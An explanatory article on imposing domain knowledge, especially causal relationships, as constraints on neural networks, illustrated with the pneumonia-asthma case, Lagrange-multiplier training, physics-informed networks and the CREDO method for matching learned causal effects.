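# Domain Knowledge as Constraints on Neural Networks: Using Causal Relationships to Prevent Unexpected Behaviour

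## Why trained networks behave unexpectedly and what a constraint is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Training does not require the resulting function to agree with what doctors, physicists or engineers already know about the problem. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build this domain knowledge into networks as constraints, which are conditions that a network's outputs, slopes (how steeply an output responds to an input) or connections must meet. The knowledge may be a physical law, a limit, a logical rule or a causal relationship. Researchers are particularly interested in causal relationships because a cause should keep having its effect when circumstances change.

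### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a much-cited project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The project team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

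A rule from a different method in the comparison put the team off. That method was less accurate but produced if-then rules people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

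If a hospital had used such a model to decide admissions, asthma would have counted in favour of sending a patient home without the care that had produced the low death rate.

The evidence that the neural networks had learned the same rule is indirect. Caruana and colleagues write that they "certainly" had, while Caruana (2017) wrote "probably" in slides for a talk. But the pattern was easy enough to find that logistic regression learned it, as did the model that Caruana and colleagues trained two decades later on 9,847 of the project's patients. That model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a person can inspect every piece. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains this too.

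An expert could have written the missing constraint in a line. If *f* is the predicted risk of death and *x* stands for everything else on the patient's record, then

f(asthma = 1, x) ≥ f(asthma = 0, x) for every x.

Of two patients alike in all other respects, the one with asthma must never get the lower risk.

### A correct answer to another question

Training did not malfunction here. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022), in *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, describe the standard recipe: take some data, a network structure and a set of weights θ, and adjust the weights to minimise a loss function, which scores the errors. For *n* records with inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the loss is typically an average:

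L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far one prediction lies from one outcome. With enough data the minimum approaches P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, as it stood when someone collected the records. The asthma rule lowers this loss. A network without it would have looked worse on any test set drawn from the same hospitals.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute the fault to how the model was used. The pneumonia data could be used to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the users wanted to know how likely that patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues therefore object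 to Caruana and colleagues' proposal to manually set the asthma term to zero or make it positive.

The objection seems to identify the problem correctly. Changing the sign puts the two patients in the proper order, but it doesn't estimate how many asthmatics would die at home, and Caruana points out in his slides that nobody could ethically collect the data needed to do so. Such a constraint is a stopgap, though still much better than the unrepaired model for anyone deciding admissions. An insurer, however, wants to know what will happen under usual care, and Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model correct for that purpose. Whether the expert's inequality should apply therefore depends on how the model is used as well as on the disease.

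Sending asthmatics home would also have created a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A network's average error is a poor guide to how well it will perform after such a shift. Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, trained 100 networks with identical settings to predict breast density from oestrogen levels and genetic instability. They then measured each network's error on nine test sets in which they had changed the mean and spread of the random noise. Error on ordinary validation data correlated very little with error on the altered sets. Because the data were synthetic, the experiment shows that validation error can fail to predict error after a shift, but not how often this happens in practice.

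### Causes, interventions and two kinds of effect

Stating what went wrong takes some vocabulary. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable in it gets its value from an assignment,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ are the variable's direct causes and Uᵢ is unexplained noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the assignment for X, puts the value x in its place and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Intervening differs from observing, and Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate the gap with umbrellas: open ones suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain. They also cite the number of storks, which predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Something like economic development may drive both, and adding storks would produce no babies.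 That is a spurious correlation, an association that does not come from the feature causing the outcome and that may vanish when conditions change.

It is tempting to file the asthma rule next to the storks, but it does not quite fit. Asthma really did get people into intensive care, and intensive care really did save them. The graph has two routes from asthma to death: a direct arrow, for the harm asthma does to a patient with pneumonia, and a detour through the care that doctors choose. The total effect of asthma lets care respond as it usually would:

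E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)],

with Y for death, A for asthma and E for the average. The direct effect holds care at some fixed level c:

E[Y | do(A = 1, C = c)] − E[Y | do(A = 0, C = c)].

(Nobody can assign asthma to a patient. The notation describes a hypothetical comparison.)

The total and direct effects of asthma can have opposite signs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under ordinary care 11% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with asthma die, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for asthmatics to 6%. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, nobody else does, and the groups are otherwise alike, the records will show death rates of 6% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. The total effect of asthma is then a fall of 5 percentage points, while its direct effect, under ordinary care, is a rise of 9. A network fitted to the records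 reproduces the fall, but the expert's constraint concerns the rise.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses an older example about a birth-control pill to explain why one might prefer to build on the direct effect. The pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which encourage clots. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it would be to become pregnant without it, which varies with marital status and other factors. Pearl calls the direct effect, by contrast, "a stable biological relationship".

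### The assumption that mechanisms stay put

Schölkopf and colleagues explain where that stability comes from with an example about weather stations. Altitude A affects temperature T, and their joint distribution splits into P(A) × P(T | A). Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so P(A) differs between them. P(T | A) should stay nearly the same, because it describes the physics that makes air colder at greater heights. The distribution also splits into P(T) × P(A | T), but those two parts may not carry over from one country to the other.

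The general principle is that a system consists of separate causal mechanisms, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) lists this as a numbered assumption called "autonomy of causal mechanisms". In *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) observe that medicine constantly relies on it, since a doctor who alters one process in the body expects the others to continue as before. They add that no simple statistical test can establish whether the assumption holds, because it concerns mechanisms and not variables, though data from several settings can sometimes show that it fails.

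Their own example compares two ways of predicting Alzheimer's disease. The gene variant APOE ε4 is a cause of the disease. If a second population merely has more carriers, P(disease | gene) stays the same and the model still works. A high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid is an effect of the disease, and by Bayes' rule

P(disease | tau) = P(tau | disease) × P(disease) / P(tau).

The right-hand side changes with the prevalence of the disease even when the biology, P(tau | disease), stays the same. A model built on tau can therefore lose its calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies) in the new population. Both halves of the example assume that there is no hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. Piccininni and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption.

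In the pneumonia case, the mechanism most likely to change was the doctors' rule for allocating care, because the model was meant to change it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, make the general point that using a prediction model to decide treatment is itself an intervention. They imagine a hospital that rations palliative radiotherapy by predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours. The model therefore ranks patients at least as well as before, and anyone monitoring its accuracy would conclude that it was working.

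### Five ways to be wrong

Constraints aim to prevent several kinds of behaviour, including the asthma rule. A network may also rely on a spurious feature. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful enough model can learn the clinical implications of a chest X-ray coming from a particular machine, a clue that is useless at a hospital with other machines.

A trained network may respond in the wrong direction when an input changes. Regression models can do the same. One example is the PREDICT equations, which estimate heart disease risk and were built from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, and the model put her five-year risk at 11%. When they switched the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. Stopping the tablets would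 surely not help her. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, had probably both raised the risk and led doctors to prescribe the tablets. The paper describes a similar reversal in a British model of covid-19 deaths, where smoking appeared protective. That model also included respiratory disease, a consequence of smoking, and so hid part of the harm. As a result, French policymakers came close to excluding smokers from shielding measures.

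Some outputs are impossible regardless of the data. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a negative rate of entropy generation, yet a network with an unconstrained output can predict one. Outputs can also contradict each other. A network that estimates six-month and one-year survival separately could predict 50% survival at six months and 60% at one year, even though everyone who survives a year has also survived six months.

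Predictions can also become erratic where data are sparse or missing. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the predicted risk drops for patients over 100. They attribute this to mild overfitting, since very few patients were older than 95. In later slides, Caruana corrects it by making the curve monotonic, so that risk never falls as age rises with the other inputs fixed. A footnote in the original paper gives another possible explanation, that people who reach such an age may be unusually hardy. If so, the correction removes a real effect. Gaps can also occur in the middle of the data. The same records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because staff had evidently coded normal readings as zero.

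### Soft and hard, inside and outside

One of the two broad ways to impose a condition on a network is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty to the loss. Training then minimises L(θ) + λ × (amount of violation), where the weight λ sets how heavily violations are penalised. This works for almost any condition one can write down, but the trained network may still violate it. *ENFORCE* (2025) also notes that loss terms on different scales can complicate training and reduce accuracy.

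A hard constraint is part of the network's construction and holds for every input the guarantee covers. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) deals with the second law this way. The network's last step passes its raw output z through the function

softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

Since eᶻ is positive for every z, 1 + eᶻ is always above 1 and its logarithm is always positive. A raw output of −5, for example, becomes about 0.007. The network therefore cannot produce a negative rate, whatever its weights or input. This guarantee covers only the sign, so a badly trained network will still give wrong positive numbers. More complex conditions require a more complex design. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, add a trainable layer for affine constraints (linear equations or inequalities in the outputs) and prove that the outputs satisfy them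 for all inputs.

People also use the word "guardrail" for checks that leave the network as it is. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, introducing a white paper on guardrails around the start of 2025, called them a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. A constraint inside the model shapes what the network computes, whereas a filter outside it only checks what goes in or comes out. For pneumonia, an outside filter would be a rule that intercepts every recommendation to send an asthmatic home. Such a rule takes little effort to add, and a hospital could use it with a model it cannot retrain. But the model's risk score would still be wrong, and would mislead anyone who used it for something else, such as ranking patients for a scarce bed. Neither a constraint nor a filter would have protected patients with chronic lung disease until somebody noticed that they needed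 protection.

### Where the knowledge goes in

Dash and colleagues classify ways of adding domain knowledge to a neural network by whether they change the input data, the loss function, or the model's structure or parameters. The asthma problem shows what each would involve.

One can change the training examples. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining without asthmatics, or relabelling them all as deaths to reflect the care they received, though they concede that this confuses care with death. One can also change the loss by adding a penalty whenever the predicted risk falls as asthma goes from 0 to 1. Cutting the connections from the asthma input removes the rule, but the pneumonia records also list wheezing, and a retrained network could use that to identify many of the same patients. Restricting the weights is easy in logistic regression, where asthma has a single weight that the project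 team could change from negative to positive. In a network, the input acts through many weights, so fixing the direction of its effect means controlling all of them together. The output layer can keep a predicted risk between 0 and 1, but this doesn't help asthmatics, because the wrong prediction was already in that range.

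## How constraints enter training: penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Changing the loss is often the easiest way to add domain knowledge, because it leaves the network's structure alone. For the asthma rule, a programmer can run the network twice on every patient in the training data, once with asthma set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and average the amounts by which asthma lowers the predicted risk:

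V(θ) = (1/n) Σ max(0, f_θ(0, xᵢ) − f_θ(1, xᵢ)).

V is zero if asthma never lowers the risk of anyone in the records. The penalised objective is then

L(θ) + λV(θ),

with λ as the fixed price of a violation. (V can also measure slopes, as it does in methods that match a network's learned effects to known causal effects.) The alternative is to state a limit and solve the constrained problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to V(θ) ≤ ε,

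where ε is the largest acceptable violation. An expert can usually name a limit. The right price is much harder to guess, since it depends on the units of the loss and on how strongly the data favour breaking the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w. Its loss on the data is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, but an expert knows that w cannot exceed 1. Within that limit, the loss is lowest at w = 1.

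For the loss (w − 3)² and the limit w ≤ 1, one possible penalty is λ × max(0, w − 1). Above the limit, the slope of the loss plus the penalty is 2(w − 3) + λ, which is zero at w = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the minimum is at w = 2, still well over the limit. The minimum reaches w = 1 only at λ = 4, and it stays there for any larger λ because the penalty is zero below the limit, where the loss alone would push w back up.

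Many people prefer a smooth penalty such as λ(w − 1)². The slope is now 2(w − 3) + 2λ(w − 1), which is zero at

w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ) = 1 + 2/(1 + λ).

With λ = 9 the answer is w = 1.2, and with λ = 99 it is 1.02. No finite λ gives exactly 1, because the squared penalty has zero slope at that limit while the loss still has a slope of −4. The two slopes can only balance above 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the price during training. It starts from a function called the Lagrangian,

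𝓛(θ, λ) = L(θ) + λ[V(θ) − ε], with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine that one player chooses θ to make 𝓛 small and an opponent then chooses λ to make it large. If V(θ) is over the limit, the opponent can raise 𝓛 without bound by raising λ. If V(θ) is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L(θ). The first player's best choice is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. In practice, training alternates between two updates:

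λ ← max(0, λ + η[V(θ) − ε])

θ ← θ − ρ × (gradient of 𝓛 with respect to θ),

where η and ρ are step sizes. The multiplier λ rises while the network violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare.

In the example, w takes the place of V and the limit is 1. Let η = 1, and let w settle after each change in λ. At λ = 0, w is 3, which is 2 over the limit, so λ rises to 2. Now w is 2, so λ rises to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, while w falls to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. λ approaches 4 and w approaches 1. If λ had started at 6, w would have settled at 0 and λ would have fallen towards 4.

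The final multiplier also shows how quickly the loss would fall if the limit were relaxed. Here it is 4, so relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 would reduce the loss by about 0.04. A large multiplier therefore means that the constraint conflicts sharply with the data. If the asthma rule had a large multiplier, someone would have to find out why.

A constraint trained with a multiplier is still a soft one, because training checks it only on the examples it has.

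### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

In the example, a fixed penalty coefficient of 4 gave the right answer. This is typical of convex problems, where the loss and the constraint are both bowl-shaped. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses a small problem to show what can go wrong. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

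When ε = 0.5, the best permitted choice is the largest one, x = π/6, because cos x falls as x rises. The loss there is about 0.87. A penalty with a fixed weight c changes the problem to minimising cos x + c sin x. This curve is arched, so its lowest point is always at one end, x = 0 or x = π/2, and no value of c gives π/6. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any c below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, while any c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the loss is the worst possible.

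The general reason is geometric. Every possible model can be plotted as a point, with its loss on one axis and the constrained quantity on the other. Minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it touches only the last of the points. If the frontier of best models bulges away from the origin, that last point is always at one end of the bulge. Changing the weight tilts the line, and the solution jumps from one end to the other, skipping the models in between.

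Ramirez and colleagues direct this criticism at sums that weight the constrained quantity itself. They exempt classical penalties, which apply only to the excess over the limit. In their problem, the penalty c × max(0, sin x − 0.5) puts the lowest point at π/6 once c is above about 1.73, but gradient descent may not find it. With c = 2, a run that starts above x ≈ 1.11 moves away from π/6 to π/2 and stays there.

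Van Baelen and Karsmakers describe a similar trap in their 2022 conference paper, *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*. In their one-dimensional example, the constraint allows w to lie between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. Gradient descent on the penalised loss can stop at w ≈ 2.27, which violates the constraint, because the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel there. Their method adds a push towards the permitted region that is always 1.5 times as strong as the gradient of the loss, so the two cannot cancel.

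They tested it on two small data sets, with 200 training examples and four random starts each. When predicting temperatures, an ordinary network satisfied 74.9% of the constraints, a penalised one 99.5% and theirs 99.96%. When predicting family spending, the ordinary network satisfied 98.7%, the penalised one only 95.9% and theirs 99.9%. Four runs are not many, but the second result suggests that adding a penalty can make a network satisfy fewer of the constraints.

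On the cosine problem, the plain multiplier updates above oscillate or get stuck at an endpoint. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them by making λ depend on the current violation as well as the running total of past violations. Training then found the right answer at every limit they tried.

### Should penalties be the default?

Ramirez and colleagues argue against using penalties when a requirement is non-negotiable. Apart from the geometry, they object to how much work tuning takes. In one test, a network that recognises handwritten digits could keep at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, and the last one kept 50.5% of the connections, which they counted as close enough. The accuracies in their appendix make this look less serious. All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, so settling for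 an overly sparse network would have sacrificed almost no training accuracy.

Their other test is more persuasive, though it used only 400 artificial points and a linear classifier. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate. The closest penalty weight gave an average probability of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight, but each extra guess requires another training run. The multiplier added about 5% to the running time in this test and under 2% in the other.

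They also argue that stated limits improve accountability. An auditor can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument seems right, particularly for a hospital that has told its doctors that asthma never lowers a patient's score.

Penalties still have advantages. They fit into ordinary training code, and they suit preferences that have no natural threshold, such as smoother curves, where a hard boundary would be arbitrary. Moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when each update estimates the violation from a small batch of examples, and the remedies add new settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues accept all of this, but argue that these difficulties call for better constrained methods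 and that an acceptable trade-off can still violate a real requirement.

### Will the constraint hold for the next patient?

Satisfying a constraint on the training records is of little use if it fails on the next patient. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out when it carries over. Their theory covers average constraints, such as V(θ) ≤ ε, and pointwise constraints, which each example must satisfy separately. Suppose one finds the network that minimises the training loss while meeting every constraint on N training examples, where

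N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / α².

Here C is a constant and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of networks is. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following hold on new data from the same distribution: the loss is within α of the best that any network in the family could achieve under the constraints, each average constraint exceeds its limit by at most α, and each pointwise constraint holds except on a set of cases with total probability at most α. Halving α takes four times as many examples. The same formula applies to learning without constraints, so in this statistical sense adding constraints makes learning no harder.

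Training a network under constraints is a non-convex problem that nobody can reliably solve exactly, so Chamon and Ribeiro prove a second result for the multiplier method. It assumes, among other things, that the losses are convex in the network's outputs, that the network can closely approximate any function in a suitable class, and that some network satisfies the constraints with some margin. Under these assumptions, the network may lose a little more accuracy than in the first result, but the guarantee on the constraints still holds. The proof of convergence also requires the network to be retrained almost completely between updates of the multipliers. In their experiments, they updated the multipliers once per pass through the data, which the proof doesn't cover, and still reported good results.

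One of those experiments has the same form as the asthma rule. A small network used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without constraints, switching the recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the people in the test set. With a pointwise constraint on the difference between the two predictions, it changed for under 1%.

Ordinary learning theory covers penalised training, but only for the total of error and violation. A total of 0.30 might consist of 0.29 of error and 0.01 of violation, or the reverse. Anyone who trains with a penalty should therefore measure the violation separately on fresh data.

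If the α in the guarantee is 1% and patients over 95 make up less than 1% of admissions, the asthma rule could fail for every one of them without contradicting the theorem. Average constraints are weaker still. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they limit neither how often individual cases violate the requirement nor how badly.

Boero and colleagues, who include Chamon and Ribeiro, also adopt a stricter definition of successful learning. The loss must not be much lower than the true constrained optimum either, since such a low loss may mean that the network violates the constraint between the training examples. They give a case in which no fixed number of examples is enough to meet this definition for every distribution. This happens when rare cases have a large effect on the best solution, because a finite sample will probably miss them. Each training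 example has its own multiplier in this approach, and they propose capping the multipliers. In effect, this lifts the constraint at the few points where enforcing it would raise the loss most. Capping makes learning from a finite sample more reliable, but in medicine those few points might be exactly the patients the constraint was meant for.

None of these guarantees applies where the distribution has no examples. Suppose a rule requires f(x) ≤ 0 and training checks it only at whole numbers. The function sin²(πx) is zero at every whole number, so it incurs no penalty, yet it rises to 1 halfway between them. More checks would help, and checking the asthma rule requires no outcomes, so a programmer can invent patients and compare the two predictions for each. But 20 yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, and a continuous measurement such as blood pressure allows infinitely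 many. Enforcing a rule on every input requires a hard constraint, such as a final layer that projects each output onto the permitted set.

### Latin squares: how much data can a rule replace?

Although a penalty guarantees so little, it might still help the network learn. *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) tested this on a puzzle whose rules are known exactly. In a Latin square of size 10, each of the numbers 1 to 10 appears once in every row and once in every column. Given a partly filled square, the network had to choose a cell and a number to put in it. With 100 cells and 10 numbers, it scored 1,000 possible moves.

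The researchers took 10,000 completed squares and emptied each one cell by cell in random order, recording every removal as an example of a good move. This produced about 730,000 examples, a quarter of which they set aside for testing. They compared random guessing with three versions of the same network. One learned from the examples alone, another also had a penalty based on the row rule, and the third had a penalty based on both the row and column rules. The penalty was

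λ × Σⱼ (Cⱼ − fⱼ)²,

where fⱼ is the network's score for move j, and Cⱼ is 0 if a simple check shows that the move breaks a rule and 1 otherwise. A solver then tested whether the square could still be completed after the network's preferred move.

With the full training set, the network trained without the rules did far better than chance but performed poorly when the square was around 60% full. Adding the rules improved the results noticeably, and the row rule alone accounted for about half of the gain. The gap widened when Silvestri and colleagues cut the training set to 300,000 and then 50,000 examples, because the network without rules got much worse while the one with both rules got only slightly worse.

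They also varied the number of completed squares while keeping the number of examples at around 700,000, which is possible because one square can be emptied in many different orders. With 1,000 squares, and even with 100, the network with both rules performed nearly as well as it had originally and much better than the network without them. The rules could make up for so much missing data probably because an example shows one good move, whereas the penalty is calculated over all 1,000 moves at once.

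The researchers also tested a filter outside the model that blocked rule-breaking moves after training. It greatly improved random guessing but barely helped the trained networks. Most of the networks' remaining mistakes were presumably moves that broke no rule at the time but made the square impossible to finish, which a simple filter cannot catch.

Silvestri and colleagues note that the experiment covers one puzzle at one size. Its rules were also certainly true, while experts are rarely that sure about causes. The penalty needed tuning as well. A weight of 1 worked well for both rules together, but 0.01 worked for the row rule alone.

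### When the physics penalty failed

Physics-informed neural networks rely on penalties more than almost any other kind of network. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and returns a physical quantity u, such as a temperature. Its only training data may be the starting state and the conditions at the edges. The rest of the loss penalizes the network for violating a differential equation at sampled points, called collocation points.

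Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed that this can fail on textbook problems. One was the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which says that a pattern moves along at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x, the exact answer is sin(x − βt). At β = 30, the network's relative error was 90%. Tuning λ changed the error but did not cure the problem: a smaller weight made training easier and produced solutions that ignored the equation.

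The network could represent the answer. When the researchers trained it on slow convection first and then gradually raised β to 30, the error fell to 2%. Predicting a short stretch of time at once also worked, and reduced one error from 93% to about 2% on an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion. They concluded that the penalty had made the loss too hard to optimise, and that the optimiser had got stuck at a poor solution.

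*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later revised that diagnosis, attributing the failures to rounding. Networks usually store numbers in single precision, which cannot distinguish 1 from 1.00000005. The standard optimiser for these problems stops when its steps become very small, and in single precision it stopped too early. When Xu and colleagues switched a failed network to double precision and resumed training, the loss kept falling without having to cross a barrier, and the error dropped steeply. This suggests that the network had not been trapped.

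Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, then found that double precision could also fail. Xu and colleagues had checked the equation at 10,201 points, but with only 144, a double-precision network failed to solve the wave equation. It satisfied the equation at the collocation points but violated it in between, much like the sin² function above. When Andersen and Matsubara added a second penalty on how quickly the violation changes around each point, the same 144 points were enough.

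The table gives the average relative error on four standard test equations. The last column also uses double precision.

| Equation | Single precision (Xu and colleagues) | Double precision (Xu and colleagues) | Extra penalty, fewer points (Andersen and Matsubara) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.0005% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn (moving boundaries between phases) | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% |

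Each explanation probably accounts for some of the failures. Overfitting to the collocation points doesn't obviously explain the single-precision failures on the dense grid, and rounding doesn't explain the double-precision failure on the sparse one. Andersen and Matsubara themselves treat the Allen–Cahn equation as a genuine optimisation problem, which higher precision largely solves.

So these networks can now solve the famous examples from 2021, but they fail on harder equations. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (Morrow, Fu and colleagues, 2026) modelled high-frequency sound in molten metal and gave the networks 136 values from a conventional simulation. Five established designs typically failed, even with double precision and a better optimiser. A shallow network built from polynomials succeeded, with errors of around 1%. For the higher vibrations of a beam,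 that network needed both double precision and the better optimiser.

*Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) states that there is still no generally reliable way to make such training well behaved. It is also hard to know which of the many proposed remedies to trust. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) found that benchmark studies often test a new method with outdated defaults for everything else, so an improvement may disappear once the rest of the training set-up is updated.

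## Matching a network's learned effects to known causal effects

A penalty can also help train a network to match a causal effect that an expert already knows. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called CREDO. The expert provides a domain prior, which is a statement of how an input affects the outcome, and training penalises the network for responding to that input in any other way.

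In the running example, a network predicts a person's body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) from calorie intake, miles run each week, number of dogs and other facts. More calories should raise BMI and more miles should lower it. But if the training records come from fit runners who eat a lot, the network may learn to associate high calorie intake with low BMI. It will then give a badly wrong answer for someone who eats as much but never runs.

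### The network as a causal model of its own output

Kancheti and colleagues draw a causal graph with two outcomes in it, the real BMI, Y, and the network's prediction, Ŷ. Only real causes have arrows into Y. Every input has an arrow into Ŷ, because the network computes Ŷ from all of them. Owning a dog may do nothing to BMI directly and still change the prediction. The prediction follows the equation

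Ŷ = f(T, Z, W),

where T is the input whose effect the expert knows, Z stands for the mediators (inputs that T influences and that in turn influence the prediction), and W is everything else. There is no noise term, since the same inputs always produce the same output.

Intervening on T only requires changing its value and running the network again. No hidden confounder can interfere, because the inputs are the only direct causes of Ŷ and all of them are recorded. The direct effect of T on the prediction is therefore always identifiable, meaning that it can be calculated from the available information.

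### Three kinds of effect

CREDO distinguishes two versions of the direct effect. The controlled direct effect is the one already defined for asthma, with the mediators held fixed. Kancheti and colleagues average it over the values found in the data:

E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t\*, Z, W)],

where t\* is a baseline value of T. The natural direct effect instead gives the mediators the values they would take at the baseline, written Z with the subscript t\*:

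E[f(t, Zₜ\*, W)] − E[f(t\*, Zₜ\*, W)].

The total effect again lets the mediators respond:

E[f(t, Zₜ, W)] − E[f(t\*, Zₜ\*, W)].

A trial of a drug that lowers BMI and also changes how much people exercise can measure three causal effects, depending on how the organisers handle exercise. If they give everyone a gym membership, so that everyone exercises, the trial measures a controlled direct effect. If they give memberships only to people who already exercise, it measures the natural direct effect. If they leave exercise alone, it measures the total effect.

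An invented example shows how much a drug's controlled direct, natural direct and total effects on BMI can differ. Suppose exercise alone lowers BMI by 3 points, the drug alone by 1, and both together by 5, and the drug raises the share of people who exercise from 20% to 60%. Among people who exercise, the controlled direct effect is −5 − (−3) = −2. The natural direct effect is −2 for the 20% who would exercise without the drug and −1 for the other 80%, which averages −1.2. Average BMI changes by 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−1) = −3.4 with the drug and by 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 without it, so the total effect is −2.8.

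A doctor who has watched patients take the drug in ordinary life knows roughly its total effect, −2.8. If a programmer enters that number as the direct effect in a network that also receives exercise as an input, the network will count part of the benefit twice. This mistake seems easy to make, because most practical experience concerns total effects.

Constraining the three effects also requires different knowledge. Constraining the controlled direct effect requires no knowledge of which inputs are mediators. Constraining the other two requires knowing which inputs T influences and how each responds, and there must be no hidden confounder between T and the mediators. Data alone cannot show which inputs are mediators, because several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Kancheti and colleagues constrained all three effects on simulated data with a known graph, where they fitted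 a separate linear regression for each mediator. They had no graph for eight real data sets, so they constrained only the controlled direct effect there.

### Why matching slopes is enough

CREDO compares slopes instead of effects. The baseline term in each formula is a constant, so it disappears when one asks how the effect changes with t. For the controlled direct effect,

d(effect)/dt = E[∂f/∂t],

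which is the network's average slope in the direction of T. The learned effect and the true effect are both zero at the baseline. If their slopes agree all the way from t\* to t, the effects must agree at t as well. Slopes also suit what experts know, since a doctor may be sure that a curve rises without knowing its height.

The slope of the total effect includes the routes through the mediators:

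dŶ/dt = ∂f/∂t + Σⱼ (∂f/∂Zⱼ) × (dZⱼ/dt).

Suppose each dog adds two miles a week to what its owner runs, and the network's predicted BMI falls by 0.5 for each weekly mile. If the network has no direct slope for dogs, the total effect of a dog is 0 + (−0.5) × 2 = −1.0, and two people who run equally far get the same prediction whether or not they own a dog. A prior on the total effect alone would not guarantee equal predictions, because a direct slope of −0.4 for dogs and a slope of −0.3 for miles also give −0.4 + (−0.3) × 2 = −1.0.

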